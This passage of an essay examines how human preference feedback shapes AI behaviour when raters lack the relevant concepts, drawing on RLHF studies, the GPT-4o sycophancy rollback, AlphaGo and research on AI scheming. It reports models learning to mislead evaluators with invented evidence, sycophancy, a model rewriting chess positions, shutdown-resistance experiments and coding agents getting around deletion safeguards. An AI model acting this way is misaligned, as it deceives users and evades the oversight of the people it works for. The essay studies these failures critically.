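Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they aren't trying to change what people value, only how they express it in their choices. In the game, this is a fair answer to anyone who suspects manipulation, because the researchers had told everyone what the van earned and lost, and they taught the rule openly.

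But people didn't always accept the rule they were taught. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), those trained on regret averaged 6.3, while those trained on partial return averaged 4.2. Many in the second group seem to have followed a rule they often thought was wrong.

Outside the game, it would also be harder to separate what raters value from how they express it. Suppose a developer teaches raters to judge a reply to a grieving person only by its immediate outcomes. They may then prefer comforting replies because they are following her instruction, or because they now think comfort is what makes a reply helpful. Nobody gave these raters a list of points beforehand, so the developer has nothing to compare their choices with.

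### Answers the teacher didn't choose

In the van game, the researchers tested whether choices that fit the algorithm's assumption better also led to better learning. They took the scoring that the algorithm had inferred from people's choices, worked out how a van would drive to maximize it, and counted the van's points under the real scoring. Training people on regret led to near-perfect driving more often than no training did. Training people on partial return led to comparatively poor driving, even though their choices fit the algorithm's assumption much better than the control group's did. With larger amounts of data, an algorithm that assumed partial return did better with choices from people trained on regret than with choices from people trained on partial return.

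Each lesson got people to follow the rule it taught in about 75% of their choices, but only one lesson helped the algorithm. The researchers could detect this difference because the van's points didn't depend on which rule people had been taught.

A developer can apply the same test to her own training of raters. Teaching is informative when it improves judgment on cases whose answers don't depend on the teacher. She could ask a colleague who hasn't seen the lesson to collect pairs with known answers, such as two programs, only one of which works, or two summaries of a contract, one of which gets the deadline wrong. She would then teach a randomly chosen half of her raters and have all of them judge the pairs. If the trained raters agree with each other more than the untrained ones do but aren't right more often, they have probably learned only her rule.

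The pairs should include some where the rule gives the wrong answer. Raters who learned to prefer caveats were right 59% of the time overall, almost the same as before their lesson. But on pairs where the answer with fewer caveats was more honest, they would be right only 5% of the time.

Judgments from a panel of experts who had no part in the lesson can substitute for known answers, but they are less reliable because the experts may have learned their standards from the same people as the trainer. For some criteria, there may be no independent answer. A developer can still teach raters her policy on hateful posts and check that they apply it. If they do, she knows that they understood the policy, but not whether it is right about which posts are hateful.

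## What does preference feedback teach when an AI behaves in a new way?

A developer can teach her raters a concept only if somebody already has it. For tax law, she can ask a tax lawyer. But training sometimes makes an AI system behave in ways nobody planned, and then she may not know what her raters need to learn.

If the raters lack a concept that other people have, she can look for those people. If the concept exists but the rating task measures something else, she can add a question. But if nobody has the concept yet, she has no expert to consult and doesn't know what question to add.

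### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Young children think a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) explain in *Concept Alignment* that adults have the concept of volume and these children don't. If the children were rating a robot that served juice, they would teach it to use tall glasses. Any adult who checked their ratings would notice the mistake.

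Adults can be in a similar position when they judge a long text or a complicated program. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after it was trained for approval. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests.

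The researchers could check these judgments because readers without a time limit had determined the correct answers to the questions, and each program had to pass a set of tests, 34 on average.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions; earlier ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions; chatbot users' general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% |
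| Programs; two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training hardly made the answers more correct, but people approved of them more often. When training used a reward based on earlier ratings, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Their overall error rate rose to 58.5%, so their judgments would have been less accurate than coin tosses as labels for another round of training.

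Wen and colleagues also found that the model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Its programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people check for. During training, the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, without any human ratings. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study usually wrote only two or three simple tests themselves. It predicted an evaluator's verdict almost as well as another evaluator's verdict did (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

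The student evaluators knew what a working program was, and with more time they would surely have caught more errors. But they had the concept only in part, since they recognized common errors more easily than unusual ones. Training removed many of the common errors, which left the students with the programs they were worst at judging. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of the time limit, because it had no group of evaluators without a limit.

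The models were small even for 2024, with about seven billion parameters, so we can infer little from the figures about how often current models mislead people. The experiment mattered because earlier researchers had mostly produced misleading behavior on purpose, for instance by training a model to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared. A method that detected this planted behavior almost perfectly did no better than chance on the models that had learned to mislead through ordinary training. Later evidence that training for approval can go wrong came from a widely used product.

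### A thumbs-up for flattery

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

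A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 7 points and an agreeable one 6, while user feedback gives them 5 and 8. If user feedback has 10% of the weight, the candid reply wins 6.8 to 6.2. At 30%, with the same scores from each signal, the agreeable reply wins 6.6 to 6.4.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that tracked sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' vague unease against the good results, and it decided to release the update.

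Sycophancy was already a known concept. Wen and colleagues cite research from 2023 on evaluators who approve flawed answers because the answers are sycophantic. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. The concept was missing only from OpenAI's process for deciding whether to release the update.

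The users didn't necessarily make a mistake either. Someone who presses thumbs-up on a flattering reply because they like it has answered the question correctly, like the rater who preferred the second goldfish poem. Many users could probably have said which of two replies was more flattering, but the button only recorded whether they liked a reply.

A single thumbs-up or thumbs-down also can't record how the rater feels later. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user may give a thumbs-up to a reply that encourages them to quit their job in anger, then deeply regret quitting a month later. Collecting more ratings that same evening wouldn't capture the regret.

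The testers noticed something without identifying it. Chang allows that people can compare things in a respect they have no name for, and "slightly off" may have been a comparison of this kind. OpenAI now says that it should have paid closer attention, and that it will block releases because of such impressions even when user tests look good. That is easy to recommend in hindsight, but the company doesn't say how often its testers had felt the same way about updates that turned out to be harmless. Without that figure, we can't tell how much weight their unease deserved.

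OpenAI also decided to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. This decision is easier to defend, but a company can add evaluations only for behavior that somebody has already named.

### A move that looked like a mistake

In March 2016, the program AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was so unconventional that professional commentators first took it for a mistake. According to Google Arts & Culture, one of them said "I think we're seeing an original move" while checking his screens for an error. Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where it had to be for AlphaGo to win.

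Rane and colleagues report that Lee said no human would have made the move. He had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move changed his mind. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," he said in a comment published by Google DeepMind.

The commentators knew that a good move is one that helps a player win, but they had no concept of a kind of good move that included move 37. Suppose AlphaGo's developers had trained it by asking professionals which of two moves was better. Most would presumably have preferred a more conventional move to move 37, and they would have agreed with one another, so the program would have learned not to play it.

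AlphaGo avoided this because it didn't need anyone to approve its moves. It first learned from games between human experts and then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, which reinforced the strategies that won. The rules of Go determine who wins, so nobody had to understand a move for the program to learn it.

Even so, a game's result depends on all its moves together, and people can disagree about which ones mattered. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), a log of the match, quotes the professional Yoo Changhyuk, who thought that Lee lost the second game because of his mistakes late in it. AlphaGo made a real mistake at move 79 of the fourth game and lost. It won the fifth after making an early move that "looked like a mistake" but might have been creative. A winning program can make bad moves, so one victory doesn't prove that a surprising move was good. Over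 hundreds of thousands of games, though, a bad habit would tend to make AlphaGo win less often.

Most AI behavior never gets even this much of a check. Suppose a model replies to a grieving person in a way that no friend or therapist has ever tried. Raters have no final score to consult, and no barrel to empty as there was for the two men who tasted leather and iron in the wine. They will probably mark the reply down if it seems odd, even if it would have helped, and training will make such replies rarer. They will probably approve of a reply that seems kind but slowly makes people more isolated, so training will make it more common.

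### Alice and the unlocked building

A developer might be able to correct for the effect of missing concepts on a person's choices. This is the idea behind *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Ho and colleagues, 2024). The paper begins with someone standing in a bike lane, waiting to cross the street. An observer who assumes that this person knows about bike lanes might conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

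Their main example is Alice, who wants a cup of coffee and strongly prefers a local bakery to a fast food restaurant. But the bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through a building that Alice doesn't realize is unlocked. So she goes to the fast food restaurant, and an observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked concludes she prefers fast food.

The researchers study this with inverse reinforcement learning, a method of working out what people want from what they do. The usual version applies Bayes' rule:

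P(R | path) ∝ P(path | R) × P(R)

Here R is what the person values. The formula says that a set of values is more plausible if it was plausible to begin with and if it makes the observed path likely. To calculate how likely the path is, the observer usually assumes that the person sees the situation as it really is. Rane and colleagues add a term C for the person's construal, the simplified picture of the situation that they are using to plan:

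P(R, C | path) ∝ P(path | R, C) × P(R, C)

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose we watch Alice on three days. On two of them, she can reach the bakery only through the unlocked building, and she buys fast food. On the third, the courtyard gate is open, and she goes to the bakery. Before watching her, we think she is equally likely to prefer either place, and equally likely to know or not know about the building. When she thinks she can reach both places, she goes to her favorite 95% of the time.

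If we assume that she knows about the building, her two visits to the fast food restaurant outweigh her one visit to the bakery, and we end up 95% confident that she prefers fast food. But if we allow that she may not know about it, the first two days are weak evidence, since she might have had no choice. The third day is then the best evidence, and we end up about 91% confident that she prefers the bakery.

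Rane and colleagues tested this in three simple mazes. Each had a pink goal, a yellow goal, and blocks that looked solid but contained "notches", lighter squares that people could walk through. They simulated people who understood the notches and people who treated every block as a wall. In the hardest case, the simulated person preferred the pink goal but didn't understand the notches, so they reached it in only one of the three mazes. The standard method inferred with high confidence that this person preferred yellow, while the method that also modeled the person's understanding correctly inferred a preference for pink.

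The researchers then showed replays of the same paths to 100 people. For each path, participants said whether the person who took it had realized they could walk through notches, and whether that person preferred the pink goal. In the hardest case, 70% correctly answered that the person preferred pink. In the other three, 98 or 99% were right about the preference.

So people take account of what someone else may not have noticed, though in the hardest case almost a third still got the preference wrong. The question about notches may also have helped participants by drawing their attention to the notches. Across the four cases, participants' answers about preferences correlated at 0.97 with the new method and 0.76 with the standard one, but four cases are too few to draw a firm conclusion from the difference.

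Rane and colleagues also give a formula for how much worse a system might perform if it ignores construals:

loss ≤ γ × Rmax / (1 − γ)² × mismatch

Rmax is the size of the largest reward, γ is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later, and the mismatch measures, from 0 to 2, how wrong the person is about what will happen next. The formula shows that the possible loss grows with the mismatch, but its limit is too loose to be much use in Alice's case. If Rmax is 1, γ is 0.9 and she is completely wrong about the building, the formula caps the loss at 180. But no plan can earn or lose more than 10 points with these numbers, so the loss couldn't exceed 20 anyway. The simulations are better evidence that the problem is real.

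The word "prerequisite" in the title is also a little too strong, because the standard method did about as well as the new one when the simulated person understood the notches. An observer needs to consider a person's concepts only when a gap in them could have changed what the person did.

The observer must also have the concept that the person lacks. Rane and colleagues had put the notches there, so they could consider that someone had overlooked them. A developer who knows about code vulnerabilities can ask whether her raters do. But nobody watching the second game against Lee could have explained the commentators' reaction by naming the concept they lacked.

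### What the evaluator thought was there

Alice's observer learns from what she does. In preference feedback, the developer learns from what people think of an AI's behavior, and they may be wrong about what it did. For example, evaluators rewarded a robot hand for hovering in front of an object because they thought it had grasped the object. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, point out that the evaluators' praise still contained useful information. A developer who knows what the evaluators believed can credit the praise to grasping instead of hovering.

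The theory describes behavior as a list of features, such as whether a program is simple or contains a flaw that an attacker could exploit. It then separates the features that are present from those the evaluator believes are present:

true value = sum over features of (amount present × how much the evaluator likes it)

feedback = sum over features of (amount believed present × how much the evaluator likes it)

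The evaluator's likes and dislikes are the same in both lines, so if the developer knows what the evaluator believed about each program, she can work out those likes and dislikes from the feedback and use them to calculate the true values.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, an evaluator gives a program 4 points because it does its job, and another program 5 because it does its job and is also simple. The developer can infer that doing the job is worth 4 points and simplicity is worth 1. But the first program also contains a vulnerability that the evaluator didn't notice. The scores would be the same whether the evaluator disliked vulnerabilities by 5 points or liked them by 5 points, because neither score reflects a belief about vulnerabilities. A learner could therefore end up rewarding them.

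Suppose the evaluator gives −1 to a third program, which does its job but has a vulnerability that they notice. Doing the job is worth 4, so a vulnerability must be worth −5. The developer can then correct the first program's score from 4 to −1, even though the evaluator never noticed its vulnerability. This correction matters because an ordinary reward model would learn the score of 4, and an AI system trained on that model's scores could learn to write vulnerabilities that people don't notice.

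The correction depends on that third program. Lang and Forré conclude that for their method to work, evaluators must sometimes believe that each possible bad feature is present. They can miss it some of the time, and they can also be wrong, since an evaluator who mistakenly suspects a vulnerability and gives a low score still reveals how much they dislike vulnerabilities. But if evaluators never think of a feature, collecting more scores can't reveal how they would judge it.

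The method could therefore help when evaluators overlook some vulnerabilities, but not when they have never heard of them. A developer can sometimes make up for this with other knowledge. In another example, about a child's taste in stories, the developer knows in advance that children who like scariness dislike moral lessons to the same degree, so she can infer one preference from the other. She is unlikely to know of such a relationship for behavior that nobody has recognized yet.

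She also has to know what the evaluators believed. Lang and Forré suggest using a very capable AI model, whose internal activity may represent features that humans miss. She could imitate the evaluators' beliefs by telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or by using an earlier version of it that might have the same blind spots. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and haven't tested it. An earlier version of the model might not miss the same things as a tired programmer who has only ten minutes.

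### Borrowed words

People who see an unfamiliar behavior tend to describe it with the closest concept they have rather than say they have none for it, as the commentators did when they called an original move a mistake. AI researchers may be making a similar error when they say a model is "scheming", which usually means covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers don't want it to have.

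*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water bird". Researchers took this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. But she might have signed "water" and then "bird" because she saw both, and nobody had worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance.

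The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped to prove that his chimpanzee Nim could use language. When he recorded and counted Nim's signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. Nim's most famous long "sentence" had 16 signs, nearly all of them repeated demands for an orange. Terrace proposed that chimpanzees had learned to keep signing until they got what they wanted.

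Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming has some of the same weaknesses. It often relies on striking anecdotes, lacks proper comparison groups, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes models as having human intentions that the evidence doesn't establish. They say they want better evidence because the risk is serious, and they don't deny that AI systems might scheme.

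One of their examples is almost the reverse of move 37, a good plan that Go commentators mistook for an error. In a study of models that played chess against a strong program, researchers counted how often the models "hacked" the game. One model, o3, tried to rewrite the positions on the board in 74% of its games, which it seems fair to call hacking. But the definition also covered unexpected moves, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. The model might also have been playing badly, so researchers using this definition could mistake an error for a plan.

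The story around a behavior can also make it seem more sinister. Suppose researchers instruct a model to finish a set of problems no matter what and also to shut itself down, and it sometimes keeps working. This sounds like resistance to human control. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a comparison in which researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If the model wavers in much the same way, its behavior in the shutdown case may be due more to conflicting instructions than to self-preservation. A rater who sees only the shutdown story has no reason to make this comparison.

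Researchers who use the term have accepted much of this. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, agree that experiments are often artificial and may show what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. They still use the word "scheming", but only for behavior that is both covert and misaligned (contrary to what users or developers want). They call behavior "scheming-related" if it is only covert, only misaligned, or might lead to scheming.

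To answer the objection that laboratory cases are artificial, they looked for cases outside the laboratory. They collected more than 183,000 transcripts of conversations with AI systems that people posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026, and identified 698 scheming-related incidents. For example, some coding agents got around safeguards against deleting files, and users lost important work. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while the number of posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold.

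This is a good reply to the complaint that models misbehave only in contrived stories, but a weaker one to the complaint about anecdotes. People post transcripts that surprise or annoy them, so we can't infer from the 698 incidents how common the behavior is, and the increase may partly reflect wider use of AI agents. The total also includes openly misaligned behavior, not just scheming.

Summerfield and colleagues compare the problem to a tennis player who calls a good serve out. An observer can't tell from one bad call whether the player is cheating or misjudged the ball, but could tell from a long run of bad calls on important points. Transcripts from different users, models and tasks are more like single calls by many players.

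There is also a case for using words about intentions, because nobody can state the hypothesis that a model is deceiving someone without saying that it represents the truth and communicates something else. Summerfield and colleagues accept this definition, and ask only that researchers establish both parts before calling a model's behavior deception. They also compare a model to an actor, whose role as a gangster tells us little about the actor. But most users only meet the model in its role as an assistant, and if the assistant reliably deceives them, that matters to them whatever the underlying model is like.

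*SchemeArena* (2026), a test of AI agents, tries to make the category more explicit. The evaluator scores an agent's reasoning and actions on several criteria and must compute the label "scheming" from the scores. This should discourage evaluators from applying the label just because a transcript looks suspicious. But the test defines scheming as the pursuit of "long-term or misaligned objectives" and doesn't require concealment, whereas Shaffer Shane and colleagues require both concealment and misalignment. An agent that openly ignores an instruction to finish a long project could count as scheming under the first definition but not the second, so raters trained on the first would penalize it and raters trained on the second would not.

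## How can a concept be built when nobody has it yet?

Researchers can argue over the definition of scheming because they have examples and a word for them. When an AI system fails in a way that has no name, somebody first has to read a lot of transcripts and notice that several go wrong in the same way. Social scientists have worked like this since the 1960s, and they call the method grounded theory. They draw their categories from the material instead of starting with a list, and they revise them as they read.

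### Fourteen kinds of failure

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues used grounded theory to find out why multi-agent systems fail. In these systems, several AI agents share a task. For example, one might plan a program, another write it and a third test it. Professionals had judged each translated passage against a list of mistakes translators already knew, but nobody had such a list for AI agents working together.

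Six expert annotators studied 200 transcripts, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, from seven popular open-source systems. They drafted types of failure from what they read, labeled transcripts independently, argued about their disagreements and revised the types. They ended up with 14 types in three groups: flaws in a system's design, agents working at cross-purposes, and failures to check the result. Three annotators who independently labeled 15 transcripts reached a kappa of 0.88.

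That is very high, but these people had helped to write the categories, and outsiders with only the written definitions might have agreed less. The agreement shows that people working separately can apply the categories, which is necessary for teaching them to a rater. It doesn't show that the categories are the right ones.

Applying the list to failures its makers never saw is more informative. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does this with three failures. In the first, agents criticized each other's views until a correct minority gave in, which is clearly a breakdown in communication. In the second, later agents in a chain committed to a confident probability without checking that the earlier evidence had any substance, which is clearly a failure to check. In the third, agents looking for a consensus anchored on a midpoint, and no single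 entry fits. The nearest entry covers agents who interpret the same target differently. An annotator who had to use the list would probably pick that entry, and the label would then hide the fact that the failure was new.

The choice of transcripts matters too. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) presents a newer taxonomy built only from failed runs, and acknowledges that it may miss problems in successful ones. Readers who see only failures also can't tell which habits caused them, since successful runs may share those habits.

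### None of the above

Volunteers can do this work as well as experts, at least when the experts give them good tools. LIGO's detectors pick up gravitational waves, faint ripples in space produced by events such as the merger of two black holes. They also pick up glitches, short bursts of noise that can hide a real signal or look like one. On the website described in *Gravity Spy* (2016), volunteers sorted pictures of glitches into 20 known classes. If a glitch didn't fit any of them, a volunteer could choose "None of the Above" and discuss it on a forum.

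Soni, Berry and colleagues (2021) explain in *Discovering features in gravitational-wave data* how this led to a new class. Volunteers' labels help to train a computer classifier. In data from 2019 and 2020, the classifier put about 12% of the glitches at the Livingston detector in Louisiana into "None of the Above". It also put some suspiciously short glitches into an existing class called Scattered Light. Both were signs that the list was missing a class.

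The tens of thousands of leftover pictures didn't yet form a concept, because they had nothing in common except that they didn't fit elsewhere. Volunteers tagged the ones that looked alike, argued about whether a given picture was a "crown", a "sparrow" or a "serpent", and used a search tool to find more like them. To propose a class, they had to give it a name, a description, a typical example and a collection of about 75 cases, and show that it was both distinct and common enough to matter.

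LIGO's experts had meanwhile noticed the same noise and linked it to ground motion. They called it Fast Scattering, while the volunteers settled on Crown. To compare the two, Soni and colleagues trained one version of the classifier on the experts' 400 examples and another on the volunteers' 265. The experts' version labeled more than 99% of Crowns as Fast Scattering, but the volunteers' version labeled only about 85% of Fast Scattering as Crown. The volunteers had found the right class, but most of their examples were quiet, so their version tended to miss louder glitches.

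One volunteer had compiled public log entries in which LIGO scientists described the shape of the noise, so the two discoveries weren't entirely independent, though Soni and colleagues call them that. Trains near the Livingston detector provide better evidence that the class is real. Both Crowns and Fast Scattering become more frequent when a train passes, and the timing of the trains doesn't depend on how anyone labels pictures.

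A class can be real but not worth teaching. Mackenzie, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Hunting for new glitches in LIGO data using community science*, reviewed two more proposals from volunteers. One was for a field of flame-like bursts that the volunteers had correctly traced to a faulty calibration device. Nearly all the examples came from less than an hour of data, and engineers had since fixed the device. Adding the class would only have confused people, so the project decided against it for now.

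The other proposal, called Vibration, came with three subclasses, based on three patterns the volunteers had seen in the pictures. These often occurred within seconds of each other, and 90% of the Livingston examples coincided with thunderstorms. The three patterns mostly had one cause, and Mackenzie and colleagues accepted Vibration as a single class.

Preference feedback usually has no equivalent of the leftover pile. In the backflip experiment, the researchers dropped the pairs that raters said they couldn't judge. A developer could instead give raters a button for flagging replies that seem wrong in a way the question doesn't cover, and have somebody read those replies. OpenAI's testers, who thought that GPT-4o felt slightly off, could have used it to say so. But raters would flag only what they recognized as not fitting the existing categories. The commentators who took AlphaGo's move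 for a mistake would not have flagged it, because they thought they already had the right category for it.

### Why the criteria arrive late

*Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) reports that comprehensive guidelines are often too much work to write, even for concepts that seem simple, and that raters fill the gaps in different ways. Developers therefore may not be able to avoid these problems by writing complete criteria before rating begins.

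Amershi (2016), in *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, uses the example of sorting items into "cat" and "not cat". Items such as a lion, a poster of a cat or a blog make this seemingly easy task hard. Most people have never had to decide whether a cat poster counts, so they have no rule to write down in advance. They decide when they see one, by which time they may have already labeled many other items.

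In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) use "concept evolution" to mean a change in a labeler's idea of a category. Amershi describes a test in which the team had nine machine learning experts label the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, the experts gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times and changed about 37 labels. Six of the nine made significantly more changes in one direction than in the other. Careless slips should go both ways about equally often, so these six seem to have changed their idea of the category.

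Kulesza and colleagues built a tool that lets people sort items into named groups within "yes" and "no". Someone who puts all the lions in one group can later change their mind about lions and move the whole group at once. People who used this tool revised their labels more often and labeled more consistently than people who used an ordinary one. These results fit together, because labelers bring old decisions into line with new ones by revising them.

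*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found the same thing among people who evaluate language models. Nine practitioners judged how well a model had picked out the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets. They marked outputs as good or bad, and software called EvalGen turned their written criteria into automatic checks. One of them said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it", and although they needed criteria to grade the outputs, they worked out those criteria by grading.

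Participants' criteria changed in two ways. Some wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two participants at first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. One of the two also gave bad grades to a couple of outputs they thought were acceptable, to stay consistent with their earlier grades, and this would have improved their score on a reliability check.

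It is hard to tell whether the change from "all" to "most" was progress. The participants may have realized that their rule was too strict for its purpose, or they may have got used to what the model produced and lowered their standards. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, since people were adapting them to the outputs they saw, and a new model will produce new outputs. A study of nine people on one borrowed task can't establish that, but it is plausible for any system that keeps changing.

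Developers therefore need to recheck early labels whenever the criterion changes. Otherwise they will pool judgments made by two different standards, with the same muddled result as pooling a rater's choices from March and June. They may be tempted to skip this step. In computer vision, *Active Annotation Translation* (2014) describes researchers who wish they had chosen a different labeling scheme but keep the old one because they don't want to relabel everything. Named groups reduce the work, because if the rule about lions has changed, only the lions need new labels.

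### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

All of these concepts came from people looking at cases. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, instead looked inside AlphaZero, an AI program that became stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself. They wanted to find anything it had learned about chess that no human knew, and teach it to people.

They represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity and used an optimization method to search for the simplest possible directions. They tested the method on themes that chess players already have names for. When they strengthened the direction for a theme, the network solved more puzzles on that theme.

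A new concept had to pass two filters. It had to contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. It also had to be teachable, meaning that another AI system that lacked the concept improved after being shown examples of it.

Four grandmasters then took a three-phase test. They first solved puzzles built around three or four of the concepts, with four puzzles for each concept. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred moves and some of its calculations. Finally they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no names or definitions for the concepts.

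One concept combined improving one's own position with restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, AlphaZero prepared to advance a pawn that was helping to shelter its own king. The grandmaster called the pawn move "not natural" but understood its purpose. Before the lesson, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's plan in none of the four puzzles on the concept, and afterward in two of four.

The published percentages imply that the grandmasters together chose AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. One grandmaster went from none to five out of 12, and another went from six to seven out of 16. On a concept about valuing space over material, one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but failed to find it in a different puzzle afterward.

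With four players and so few puzzles, the size of the improvement is very uncertain. The puzzles in the final test may have been easier, and no comparison group took both tests without the lesson. The grandmasters may have learned only that the answer was usually the move they would normally reject. But the scores may also understate what they learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one, which counted as wrong.

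Chess also made the project easier than most. Schut and colleagues counted a move as correct if AlphaZero preferred it, which is reasonable because AlphaZero wins. A developer who found an unfamiliar direction inside a chatbot would rarely have such a standard to judge it by.

### Reading the concept off the choices

Raters' choices can also contain a pattern that nobody, including the raters, has described. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find such patterns without deciding beforehand what to look for.

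They took pairs of answers from seven feedback datasets, turned each answer into an embedding and subtracted one embedding in each pair from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, then learned to describe these differences with 32 features, of which only about four apply to any one pair. For each feature, a language model read five pairs in which the feature was strong and wrote a short description, such as "uses emojis". A regression then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, with length held constant.

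The features recovered about two thirds of what a reward model could predict about raters' choices. In one dataset, raters had explained some of their choices. At least one of the four features matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for four features chosen at random from those that didn't apply.

Some of the results would worry a developer. On LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and using headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19. In Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. Raters may have been right to prefer a direct answer where one was possible, but a model could learn from these preferences never to sound unsure.

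A description of a feature doesn't explain why people responded to it. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that emphasized sustainability lost 34 points, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability had nothing to do with what the users had asked.

Movva and colleagues also distinguish the preferences raters express from those a dataset can measure. If both answers in every pair are equally flattering, nobody can tell from the choices whether raters like flattery. This is a serious limit for a new behavior, because the developer has to show raters pairs that differ in it before she knows what it is. She is more likely to include such pairs if she takes the two answers from different models or asks one model for deliberately varied answers. She can also check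 how the answers differ before paying anyone to rate them.

The links this method finds are correlations. The team also left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings probably don't capture whether an answer is true. The method could therefore reveal that raters like confident answers, but not that those answers were false. It also drops any feature whose description fails to predict where the feature appears. That makes sense for summarizing a dataset, but the dropped features are another "None of the Above" pile, and some may be worth reading for someone looking for behavior that has no name yet.

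A developer who understands a pattern can correct it. On LMArena, the feature for refusals was strongest in pairs where one answer refused a harmful request and the other complied. Movva and colleagues already knew that these refusals were right, so they were able to reverse the labels of the 1,000 strongest examples and train a reward model on the result. The model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), and its other abilities didn't suffer.

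### Written principles and AI judges

Another option is to write down how the AI system should behave and have a language model judge its answers against the text. The leading developers now rely heavily on such texts and have moved away from trying to list every desired behavior. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models mostly explains the reasons for good behavior, with firm rules for some high-stakes cases. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and transparency, and retired much of its detailed advice on style, reasoning that a more capable model needs judgment in situations its instructions don't cover.

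A general principle like "Don't mislead the user" applies even to ways of misleading people that no one has invented yet. But it helps only if whoever applies it can see that the new behavior is misleading, and that takes the same kind of recognition that a human rater might lack.

EvalGen gives a small example of how a written criterion can fall short. All nine participants wanted the model's output to contain no entities with hashtags. One of them meant that the model shouldn't list Nike at all if a tweet said "#Nike". Another meant that it should list Nike without the symbol. The software gave both of them the same check, which looked for the hashtag character. This suited the second person but not the first. The first person's grades couldn't correct the problem, because every version of the check that the software produced was based on the same interpretation.

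The check was a few lines of code, so it was perfectly consistent. Shankar and colleagues conclude that a better language model wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the participants hadn't put everything they meant into words. Language models that act as judges have also been inconsistent. Some have favored an answer because of its position in a list, and in Wu's experiment some accepted a false statement about which answer they had chosen. Newer models may well be more consistent, but a judge that applied a principle the same way every time could still misinterpret it.

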